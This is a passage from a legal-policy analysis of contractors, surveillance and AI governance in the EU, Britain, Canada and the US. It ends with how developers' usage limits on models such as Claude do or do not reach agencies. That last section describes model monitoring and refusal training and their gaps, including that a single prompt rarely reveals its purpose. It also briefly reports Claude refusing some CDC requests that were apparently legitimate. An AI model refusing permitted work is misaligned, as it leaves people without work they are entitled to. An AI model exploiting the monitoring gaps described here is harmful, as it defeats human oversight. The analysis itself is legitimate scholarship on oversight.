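The purchase came before the order, but the order might not have prevented it. The ban on indirect use applies only when an agency has determined that the spyware is risky, and an agency cannot assess a tool it does not know its contractor is using. Landmark's maker could also argue that a tool for locating phones is not spyware unless it gets into the phone. A contract term requiring Riva to name its tools before starting work would have addressed the FBI's ignorance more directly than the order did.

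## How Europe, Britain and Canada treat the same problem

In the American cases, much depends on who carried out a search or made a decision, and a company counts as the government only if it meets one of the state action tests. Some European, British and Canadian rules depend instead on what kind of work the company does, and others on whether it got its data lawfully. A government should find it harder to escape either kind of rule by hiring a company, and courts and regulators have applied several of them.

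### Police work under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds the providers that put AI systems on the market and the deployers that use them. A company that builds and runs a system can be both. A police force that brings in contractors to operate a system under its control remains the deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines law enforcement as activities carried out by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf" to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, enforce sentences or protect public security. A private company can itself be a law enforcement authority if national law gives it public powers for those purposes.

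This definition matters most for the ban on live biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces, voices or other physical traits with a database, without their active involvement and with little or no delay. Nobody may use such a system for law enforcement in places open to the public, except that the police may use one to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions apply only if the member state has passed a law allowing such use.

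*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain when a company acts on behalf of the police. The police must have delegated the task or asked for help in a specific case, and they must "instruct on all major aspects" and supervise the work. A transport company that guards its stations under police instructions meets this test, but a company that fights crime on its own account does not. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

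New Orleans would be a hard case under this reading. Bryan Lagarde compiled Project NOLA's watch list himself, and the police never instructed him on all major aspects of the work. Even a detective who asked him to find a phone thief seems to have supplied only photographs. A European court could still treat the police as deployers, since officers received the alerts on an app and acted on them. But if the court followed the Commission's test strictly, a police force could weaken the case against its supplier by supervising the supplier less.

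The ban also does not cover searches of recorded video. The police may film a concert crowd and run face recognition on the footage after an incident, subject to the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems.

Two other bans apply to private companies more directly. One forbids AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission gives the example of a police force that asks a company to search banking, communications and location data for potential human traffickers. The Commission reasons that the ban would be easy to circumvent if it did not cover companies. The ban does not cover a business that profiles its customers only to protect its own interests.

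The other forbids AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. This applies whether or not the company has any police customers, and the Commission's main example closely resembles Clearview AI. But the ban doesn't cover searching a database that already exists. Under the AI Act, a company that stopped scraping before the ban took effect could keep its old database, though data protection law would still apply.

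Foreign police forces that cooperate with the EU, and companies working for them, can fall outside the Act if the cooperation agreement contains adequate safeguards. European police who receive the results must still make sure that their own use of them complies with EU law. They therefore cannot treat a foreign match the way American federal agents once treated evidence under the "silver platter" doctrine, which let them use what local police had seized illegally.

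None of these bans clearly covers the hypothetical protest list. The vendor uses phone locations and social media posts instead of live biometrics, and attending a protest is not a crime, so the list does not clearly fall under a ban on predicting crime.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, which apply from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

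The same regulation delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including the requirements for human oversight. The National Law Review reported that the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

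Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design has not changed. The 2030 provision does not expressly cover systems used on behalf of public authorities, although the Act's high-risk category for police AI does cover systems used on behalf of the police. A vendor that runs an older system itself and sends the police only the answers could therefore argue that no public authority uses the system and that the 2030 deadline does not apply.

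### An exemption that also covers contractors

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military work, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. American AI rules also exempt national security systems. The European wording extends an agency's exemption, rather than its restrictions, to a company acting on its behalf. The European Commission confirms that a private operator may run live face recognition for an intelligence agency without being subject to the Act.

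The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same system to the police and to an intelligence agency must make it comply with the Act, and a police force that borrows an intelligence agency's system must follow the Act while using it. The intelligence agency's own use remains exempt in both cases.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work. Officials who fear violence at a march could describe their monitoring as either. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security fairly narrowly, as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. It has also held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. Monitoring an ordinary protest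 should not qualify, but a court could only rule on it if someone found out about the monitoring and brought a case.

### Police suppliers under data protection law

EU data protection law deals with purchases more directly than the AI Act, because it regulates "processing", which includes collecting, consulting and using personal data. A police force processes location records whether it buys or demands them, and an officer processes personal data just by looking it up on a vendor's screen. The question of whether a purchase counts as the regulated act, still unsettled in the United States, therefore hardly arises under EU law.

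The main EU law on police use of personal data is the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each member state has turned into national law. Any processing must be necessary for a police task and have a basis in law. If the data reveals political opinions, the processing must be strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards. The police must also show that a law authorises it, that it protects somebody's vital interests, or that the person obviously made the information public. The last condition may cover a selfie that a marcher posted from a protest, but it does not cover location data that the marcher's phone sent to an advertising exchange.

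When a company handles personal data for the police, the police are the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the company is a processor. The company may act only on the controller's instructions, needs written permission to hire a subcontractor, and must delete or return the data when the work ends. Automated systems must log when and why someone consulted or disclosed data and, as far as possible, who did so. If the company starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data, the law treats it as a controller, with a controller's duties. A person harmed by unlawful processing can seek compensation from the controller, even if the controller hired a company to process the data.

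Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, a data broker is normally a controller rather than a processor, because it collected its records for its own business before the police became a customer. It therefore needs its own lawful basis for collecting and selling them. This is the largest difference from American federal law, which has no general privacy statute for private companies.

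Sweden's data protection authority used these rules against the national police in February 2021. It fined the force 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had searched the database of a private supplier, Clearview, without authorisation and the force had not assessed the risks. The fine was small for a national police force, but it came from an outside regulator, whereas San Francisco imposed no consequences when its officers asked other agencies for face searches.

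EU law also gives people some protection when the customer is an intelligence agency. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a government orders phone companies to pass data to its security services, because the companies must process the data to comply. In a related case decided the same day, it said that only national law applies when a state acts directly, without placing duties on companies. A voluntary sale places no duty on the seller, so the agency's side of a purchase is probably outside EU law, though the seller must still obey the GDPR. The difference between demanding data and buying it, which is so important in American law, therefore also matters in Europe when national security is involved.

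Clearview has tried to benefit from its customers' exemptions. Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, and the tribunal considered their activities outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that a private company is not exempt merely because it serves foreign governments, and it sent the case back.

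### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Each country must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf" (text from the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), so it covers a contractor running a system for a government.

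The treaty requires less of countries when companies use AI on their own behalf. Countries must still "address risks and impacts" from that use in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but they may either apply the treaty's obligations to the companies or take other measures. Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through the AI Act, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported.

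If a data broker collected its records on its own initiative, only the weaker duty covers that collection, even though the stronger duty covers the agency's later use of the records.

The treaty also has a broad national security exemption. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

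The treaty does not bind anyone yet. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three member states must still ratify.

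### Functions of a public nature in Britain

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 forbids public authorities to violate the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects rights including privacy and free expression. Anyone with some "functions of a public nature" counts as a public authority, except when the particular act is private. When Parliament debated the bill, the government gave the example of a security company that runs a prison and also guards shops. The Act would apply to its work in the prison but not in the shops.

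In *YL v. Birmingham City Council* (2007), Britain's highest court read these words narrowly. The city had a statutory duty to arrange care for YL, an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, and paid a company called Southern Cross to house her in one of its care homes. After a dispute about her family's behaviour on visits, the company told her to leave. She argued that this would violate her right to respect for her home.

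The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three votes to two that Southern Cross was not performing a public function. The majority distinguished between arranging care, which was the council's job, and providing it, which the company did for profit under a contract. They also thought it odd that a resident whose fees the council paid should have rights against the home that residents who paid their own fees lacked. Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale dissented. Hale stressed that the state had taken responsibility for looking after people like YL and was paying for it in the public interest.

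The result closely resembles *Blum v. Yaretsky*, in which the US Supreme Court held that New York's nursing homes were private despite their public funding. A test based on function did no better here than the American one, because the judges could choose how to describe the function. They separated arranging care from providing it, and the company's work then looked like ordinary business.

The following year, Parliament reversed the result for care homes through the Health and Social Care Act 2008, which made it a public function for a home to look after someone under such an arrangement with a council. The Care Act 2014 extended this to personal care in people's own homes. But these Acts changed the rule only for care. In 2024 a judge held that a private home providing mental health aftercare was still outside the Human Rights Act, and Parliament had to legislate again in 2025.

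Parliament has not passed a similar correction for surveillance. Even without one, a company that ran live face recognition for a police force would probably count as performing a public function, as a company running a prison would. But a data broker could argue, as Southern Cross did, that it sells the same service to everyone.

The police remain bound whatever the company's position, and British cases show that their own duties can matter more. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data because it considered the data commercially confidential. The judges thought the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their legal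 duty to consider equality.

The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, has also ruled on a police database much like the protest list. British police kept dozens of entries about John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties who had never been convicted of an offence, in an "extremism" database. In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the Court accepted that the police had grounds to collect the information but held that keeping it violated his right to privacy, especially because it revealed his political opinions. The Court's reasoning would apply equally to a list the police had bought.

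### Government programmes in Canada

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments, and the Supreme Court of Canada extended it to some private bodies in *Eldridge v. British Columbia* (1997). Three people sued because the province's health system did not provide sign language interpreters. One of them, Linda Warren, could not understand what the nurses and doctors were telling her when she gave birth to premature twins.

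The hospitals were not part of the government, and in 1990 the Supreme Court had let a Vancouver hospital make doctors retire at 65 because the Charter did not cover its staffing policy. In *Eldridge*, the court unanimously held that the Charter did apply when hospitals provided treatment under the province's public insurance scheme. Justice Gérard La Forest reasoned that the Charter binds private bodies when they carry out a specific government policy or programme, since governments could otherwise avoid it by delegating their work. The court found that the hospitals had breached the Charter by discriminating against deaf patients.

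A hospital can thus be private when it retires a doctor and public when it treats a patient. American law draws a similar line between the private school's staff in *Rendell-Baker* and the prisoner in *West*, but *Eldridge* goes further because it doesn't require a function that only governments have traditionally performed. YL would have had a good case under *Eldridge*, since the care home was carrying out the council's statutory scheme. A company tracking people for the police under contract, as in Baltimore, would also have trouble denying that it was carrying out a specific government programme.

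La Forest added that serving the public in a general sense is not enough. A broker that sells location records to many customers does not carry out a particular government programme, even if one customer is the police.

Canadian search law partly makes up for this. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they asked an internet company for the name behind an online address, even though the company gave it voluntarily. In *R. v. Reeves* (2018), it held that a woman could not give up her partner's rights in a computer they shared. Orin Kerr argues nearly the opposite, that a company can consent on its users' behalf. Neither case involved a purchase, but in Canada a supplier's willingness does little to help an agency justify a search.

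### The Mounties and Clearview

Canada's response to Clearview is the clearest example of a test based on the source. In February 2021, the federal privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, and three provincial counterparts found that the company had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting billions of images of people without their consent. That June, Therrien reported that the national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), had also broken the law.

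The RCMP at first told the federal Privacy Commissioner's office that it was not using Clearview, but its officers had run hundreds of searches through paid and trial accounts. The force said it had used the service mainly to identify and rescue child victims of sexual abuse, yet it could not satisfactorily account for most of the searches.

The federal Privacy Act lets an agency collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of its programmes or activities. Therrien reasoned that an agency has no legitimate programme of collecting what its supplier obtained illegally, so the RCMP's own collection was unlawful. The RCMP argued that the Act does not require an agency to check whether a private supplier followed the law, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. The text of the Act partly supports that argument, because it does not mention the supplier's conduct. Therrien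 asked Parliament to make the duty explicit.

He could only make recommendations, but the RCMP accepted them even though it disagreed with him, and set up a programme to assess new technologies before officers use them. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta later ordered it to stop collecting images of their residents and delete those it had. British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld that province's order in 2024. In 2025, an Alberta judge found that part of Alberta's consent rule violated freedom of expression by restricting too much use of public internet material.

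Despite the RCMP's new procedures, Therrien's successor, Philippe Dufresne, reported in February 2024 that the force had not properly checked whether another supplier's data complied with Canadian privacy law. The product was Babel X, a search tool from Babel Street, which also sells location data to American agencies.

Therrien's approach would make the legality of a purchase depend on everything that happened to the data beforehand, which American law generally does not do. But the approach was unusually easy to apply to Clearview, because he had investigated the company himself. A broker's location data may come from hundreds of apps through several companies, and an agency that made a few inquiries could claim to have found nothing wrong.

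### When the supplier has broken no law

Suppose the vendor of the protest list collected all its data lawfully, with genuine consent, and sells the list to an intelligence agency. Therrien's reasoning would not help the marchers, because the source was lawful. If the vendor offers the same product to other customers, a court might find that it is neither performing a public function nor carrying out a specific government programme. The AI Act would not apply, and a government could leave the transaction outside the Council of Europe's treaty. The agency would still have to respect human rights, but a marcher would need to know about the list to complain.

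Britain has closed part of this gap. Its intelligence agencies need a warrant, approved by a minister and a senior judge, to keep and examine large sets of personal data about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A lighter procedure applies to data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A 2024 law extended the warrant requirement to datasets that stay on another organisation's computers, which covers some cases where an agency searches a vendor's database. But the extension does not apply if the agency's access is generally available, including access that anyone can buy. It also concerns agencies that examine the data themselves, so an agency that asks the vendor to search and receives only names may not need one of these warrants.

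## What federal AI rules cover when a contractor runs the model

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. For government agencies, the closest equivalent is a pair of memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), both signed on April 3, 2025. Vought's memorandum on using AI (M-25-21) contains the safeguards for high-impact systems. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) (M-25-22) covers buying AI. Both apply to some work by contractors, but their limits differ, so a contract can fall under M-25-21 but not M-25-22.

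The use memorandum covers AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency, so it applies to a model that a vendor runs on its own computers to do the agency's work. But if nobody tests the vendor's model, only the agency has broken the rule, unless their contract says otherwise.

### What an agency must do about high-impact AI

Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and let users and the public send feedback. People affected by its decisions must get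 a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

Under Vought's memorandum, if a vendor keeps its code, model and data to itself, the agency must test from outside, either by sending queries and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. An agency that planned to buy the protest list could first ask the vendor who attended a staff conference, then compare the answer with the sign-in sheet. That would measure the vendor's accuracy, at least for conferences, but would reveal little about how the vendor collected its data, which the impact assessment must also describe.

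The memorandum lets agencies avoid these duties in two ways. A pilot program is exempt if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the memorandum sets no maximum length or number of people. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days.

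The memorandum does not cover some automated decisions because the software is too simple to count as AI. Its definition leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". A federal agency that hired a company to run fixed rules like those in Michigan's unemployment system could argue that it was not using AI.

### When an output is "a principal basis"

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal or other significant effect on, among other things, someone's civil liberties, privacy, safety or access to government services. Because the output need only be "a" principal basis, it can qualify even if the official also relied on something else. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an official's sign-off does not exempt it. But according to a footnote, AI can contribute to an important decision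 without being a principal basis for it.

The memorandum presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying suspects, monitoring social media and tracking people's locations, which together describe most of what the vendor did to produce the protest list. But the presumption depends on the AI being a principal basis for an agency action. An agency could say that the list only gave it leads, as police departments say of face recognition matches.

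How good that answer is depends on the decision. By the time of an arrest, officers may have interviews and video, and the vendor's list may be a minor part of the case. But the agency decided much earlier to open a file on a particular marcher, and the list may have been its only reason for choosing that person. Opening a file affects someone's privacy, so the list should count as high-impact at that point even if no arrest follows.

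The agency makes this judgment itself. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision as far as law and policy allow. There should therefore be some public record when an agency relies on the "leads" argument.

The purchasing memorandum adopts the use memorandum's definition of high-impact AI but confusingly paraphrases it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. A contracting officer who read only the paraphrase could conclude that a vendor's score did not qualify because an interview counted for slightly more. The paraphrase was probably a drafting error, like the memorandum's cross-reference for its privacy rules, which points to a paragraph about buying American. The use memorandum's broader wording should prevail because the purchasing memorandum defers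 to it for the definition.

### Laboratories, classified networks and intelligence agencies

Both memoranda exclude government-owned facilities that contractors operate. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, belongs to the Energy Department, but a contractor runs it. If that contractor uses AI to screen job applicants, no covered agency is using the AI. The exclusion should matter less when a laboratory builds or runs a model for the department's own decisions, because the laboratory is then working on behalf of a covered agency. The exclusion would have almost no effect if everything such a laboratory does counted as work on the department's behalf, though one could argue for that reading.

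Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems. The federal statute defining those systems includes ones a contractor operates for an agency, so the exemption extends to the company, much as the European one does. Commercial models are now entering these systems. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' AI on its classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis" and support military decisions, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

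The use memorandum exempts AI while an agency is using it in a national security system, but the purchasing memorandum exempts AI that an agency acquired for such a system. Suppose a department buys a model for a classified network, then lets its personnel office use the same licence to rank job applicants. The use memorandum applies to the ranking, but the purchasing memorandum did not apply to the original contract, so the department may have no right to the information it needs from the vendor.

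Intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole purchasing memorandum. Under the use memorandum, they must still do some administrative work, such as appointing a chief AI officer, but they are only encouraged to follow the safeguards for high-impact AI.

ICE must follow the safeguards for high-impact AI, and Homeland Security's intelligence office must follow the intelligence agencies' framework for bought data, but neither is bound by the other's rules. The department could order the protest list through either office without having to follow both sets.

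### AI that the agency did not order

The purchasing memorandum also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. An agency must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. Word processing software that corrects grammar is probably excluded, but software that people buy mainly for its AI is probably covered.

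The use memorandum's scope clause has no such exception, because it applies to the AI function rather than the product containing it. If an immigration officer relies on the summary feature in ordinary office software to assess an asylum claim, that use could be high-impact even though nobody treated the software as an AI purchase. Vendors can also add AI features after the sale. The purchasing memorandum suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new features, but this would help only if the memorandum covered the original contract.

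The most important exclusion for outsourced analysis covers AI "used incidentally by a contractor" while performing a contract. The memorandum's example is AI that a contractor chooses to use when it is "not directed or required to fulfill requirements". An agency that orders a report and leaves the method to the company may therefore not count as buying AI under the memorandum, even if a model wrote the entire report.

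Read more narrowly, "required to fulfill requirements" could mean either that the contract demands AI or that nobody could do the work without it. The budget office interpreted the Privacy Act's contractor clause in the second, more practical way. Under that approach, an order to read ten million social media posts overnight would involve AI even if it didn't mention any. But it would remain doubtful whether the rules cover many other orders. For example, a vendor could produce the protest list with ordinary database searches and a few analysts, so its choice to use a frontier model would look optional.

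Two other parts of the purchasing memorandum clearly address AI that contractors use. One requires agencies to have policies, including contract terms, that ensure compliance with privacy law whenever "an agency contractor uses an AI system or service" to handle federal information about identifiable people. Agencies must involve senior privacy officials early, including before asking for bids. Federal information includes information that someone creates or collects for the government, so the finished protest list should qualify. The vendor's location database probably does not qualify, because the vendor built it for its own business.

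This privacy duty probably applies despite the exclusion for incidental use, because personal information needs the same protection whether the contractor was told to use a model or chose to. But how the two provisions fit together is not obvious, and an agency could argue that the exclusion comes first and the duty covers only contractors whose contracts call for AI. The duty is limited to ensuring compliance with existing privacy law and policy, and does not add a test for accuracy or a right of appeal.

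The other provision requires agencies to decide whether any circumstances justify asking bidders to disclose their use of AI, because the Office of Management and Budget expected vendors to increasingly use AI in work where the government had not anticipated it. An agency that considers the question and decides not to ask for any disclosure still complies.

### One order, two answers

Suppose ICE orders the protest list under a new contract that does not mention AI, and the vendor decides to use a frontier model. Under the use memorandum, the vendor is using AI on ICE's behalf. If ICE opens investigations based on the names, the use is arguably high-impact, and ICE would have to apply all the safeguards. Under the purchasing memorandum, the same AI looks incidental, so most of the rules for AI contracts do not apply.

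Those rules would have given ICE the means to perform its duties. A covered contract must ensure compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI and let the agency evaluate the system regularly. The vendor must allow enough access and time for an independent evaluation or, where appropriate, run the tests itself under close supervision. When the agency evaluates the system itself, it should use data the vendor cannot see, so the vendor cannot tune the model to the test. The contract must also bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's nonpublic data and results without explicit consent.

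Without these terms, ICE could still send test questions to the vendor, but it would depend on the vendor's goodwill for most other information. ICE could also have negotiated the same terms voluntarily, but only if someone there had realised that the vendor might use AI. The memorandum does not require anyone to ask whether a vendor will use it.

Older contracts can produce the same mismatch. The purchasing memorandum applies only to solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025 and to renewals or extensions after that date, whereas the use memorandum also covers existing AI. Even when the purchasing memorandum covers a contract, its terms may not reach a company that rents its model to the main contractor. The memorandum suggests favoring bidders that name their subcontractors and integrators, but it does not require a flow-down clause, which would make the main contractor pass these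 terms on to its suppliers.

The national security exemption covers the most sensitive uses and may be the most dangerous of these gaps for the public, but it applies whether an agency runs the model itself or hires a company. The gap around incidental use matters more for outsourcing, because an agency creates it by ordering an answer instead of a tool. That gap also weakens the use memorandum, since an agency cannot test or assess a model it does not know about. The budget office could close most of the gap by requiring vendors to disclose any AI that materially shapes what they deliver about identifiable people. Vendors would object to the paperwork, but a rule limited to personal information would not apply to a contractor who uses a chatbot to edit an invoice.

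### The June 2026 memorandum on national security

National security systems fall under a different document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It is mainly an order to adopt AI faster, but it also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* and "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a framework, issued with Biden's memorandum, that barred national security agencies from using AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights.

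NSPM-11 has its own surveillance ban. The military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role may not develop or use AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This adds little, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. An agency that believes it may buy location data without a warrant would see nothing in the ban to stop it from using a model to analyse the data. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to civil liberties and privacy law, which is a fair criticism of its surveillance ban.

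The ban also has no clause covering AI that a vendor uses on an agency's behalf. It applies to AI that the agencies develop or use. The government could hardly deny all responsibility for a company it had hired to watch someone, especially since NSPM-11 makes agency heads accountable for civil liberties. But the budget office's wording would have settled the point and been easy to add.

NSPM-11 addresses companies more directly in its rule on ending contracts. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor, so an agency could use the rule against a model developer that sells through an integrator. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for national security reasons, but must report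 each one to two presidential advisers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies themselves to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

A vendor that kept carrying out unlawful surveillance could in principle lose its contracts this way, but the official who would have to end them may run the agency that ordered the surveillance.

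Another NSPM-11 policy requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that national security staff depend on. NSPM-11 came months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A company that repeatedly tried to enforce such limits by cutting off its model could lose its contracts. The power to terminate contracts therefore seems more likely to affect a supplier that resists surveillance than one that helps with it.

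Like Vought's memorandum, NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A person tracked by a contractor would have to rely on some other law.

### The policies due in September

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to documents due within 90 days, or by September 3, 2026. The budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The Secretary of War had to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

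It is unclear whether the government has issued either document. The revision of the weapons directive was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest update. Some of the rules may never become public, because NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex.

How the governance policy affects contractors depends mainly on how closely it follows the civilian rules. Under NSPM-11, the policy must "maximize consistency" with requirements such as Vought's, but only "to the extent appropriate". If it keeps the words "by or on behalf of", it would cover a company that runs a model for an intelligence agency. The administration was stricter about cybersecurity. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), also from June, sets security requirements for these systems that equal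 or exceed those for other federal systems. A similar minimum for AI would have ruled out a policy weaker than the civilian one.

The Department of Defense's weapons directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons that the department acquires as well as those it develops, so buying a finished weapon from a company does not avoid the rules. The rules are meant to ensure that a weapon works as expected, operates within geographic limits and allows its operators to stop it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weakening the safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths.

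Congress could write some of this into law, which a new administration could not simply withdraw. In 2026, a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defense bill. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate rules' prospects as uncertain.

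### What the public can check

Vought's memorandum requires agencies to publish records that outsiders can use to judge compliance. Each agency must post an inventory of its AI uses every year and a compliance plan every two years until 2036. It must also publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, or say that it has none. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories and the waiver reports, and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses.

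These records depend on what the agency knows. If a vendor chose on its own to use a model and never told the agency, the inventory will probably not include it. Waiver counts can also mislead, because an agency doesn't need a waiver for a use it decides is not high-impact. An agency with no waivers might be following every safeguard, or it might be classifying its riskiest uses as not high-impact. The published classification decisions are therefore worth reading alongside the waivers, particularly where an agency describes a vendor's output as a lead.

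The agency also does most of the checking. Even the independent reviewer of an impact assessment works for the agency. At Homeland Security, nobody exposed the missing privacy assessments for location data until an inspector general did.

GAO or an inspector general could learn more about contractors by starting with the contracts instead of the inventory, which would omit any model the agency had never heard of. Auditors could sample an agency's orders for reports, scores and lists of people, ask each vendor which models it and its suppliers used, and compare the answers with what the agency had published. They could then ask the officials who received the work how they used it and whether they had any reason besides the vendor's work to choose the people named.

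## Limits set by AI developers, and what happens to them in the supply chain

Some AI developers have usage policies that forbid uses of their models that the law allows. An agency that gets a model through an intermediary may never have accepted those policies. The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because two lawsuits in 2026 put much of the evidence on the public record.

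### How a usage policy reaches an agency

A developer that sells directly to an agency can put its limits in their contract. If the agency buys through an integrator or cloud reseller, the developer usually has a contract only with that intermediary, which has a separate contract with the agency. If the second contract leaves out the developer's limits, the agency hasn't agreed to them. The developer can still act against the intermediary, for example by ending its licence, but that may also cut off customers who did nothing wrong.

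Anthropic's model, Claude, first reached the military through intermediaries. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude on a platform run by Palantir, with Amazon supplying the cloud computing. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, also on partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these partners accepted a looser usage policy than commercial customers did. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

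Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. On its commercial service, software can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. The monitoring in Claude Gov only gave each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic could not read. Anthropic also could not see the prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and that limit stays with the model wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic and its partners then arranged a more suitable version. But refusals are a crude substitute for a usage policy, because a single prompt often reveals little about the project behind it. A request to match phone coordinates to home addresses could come from people searching for a missing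 child or from the makers of the protest list.

The developer also controls the next version. To update a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch the model like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before using it. A developer that objected to how the military used its model could withhold the replacement, but the military would still have the old one.

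### The two limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement directly with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million. The next month it agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government under a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government.

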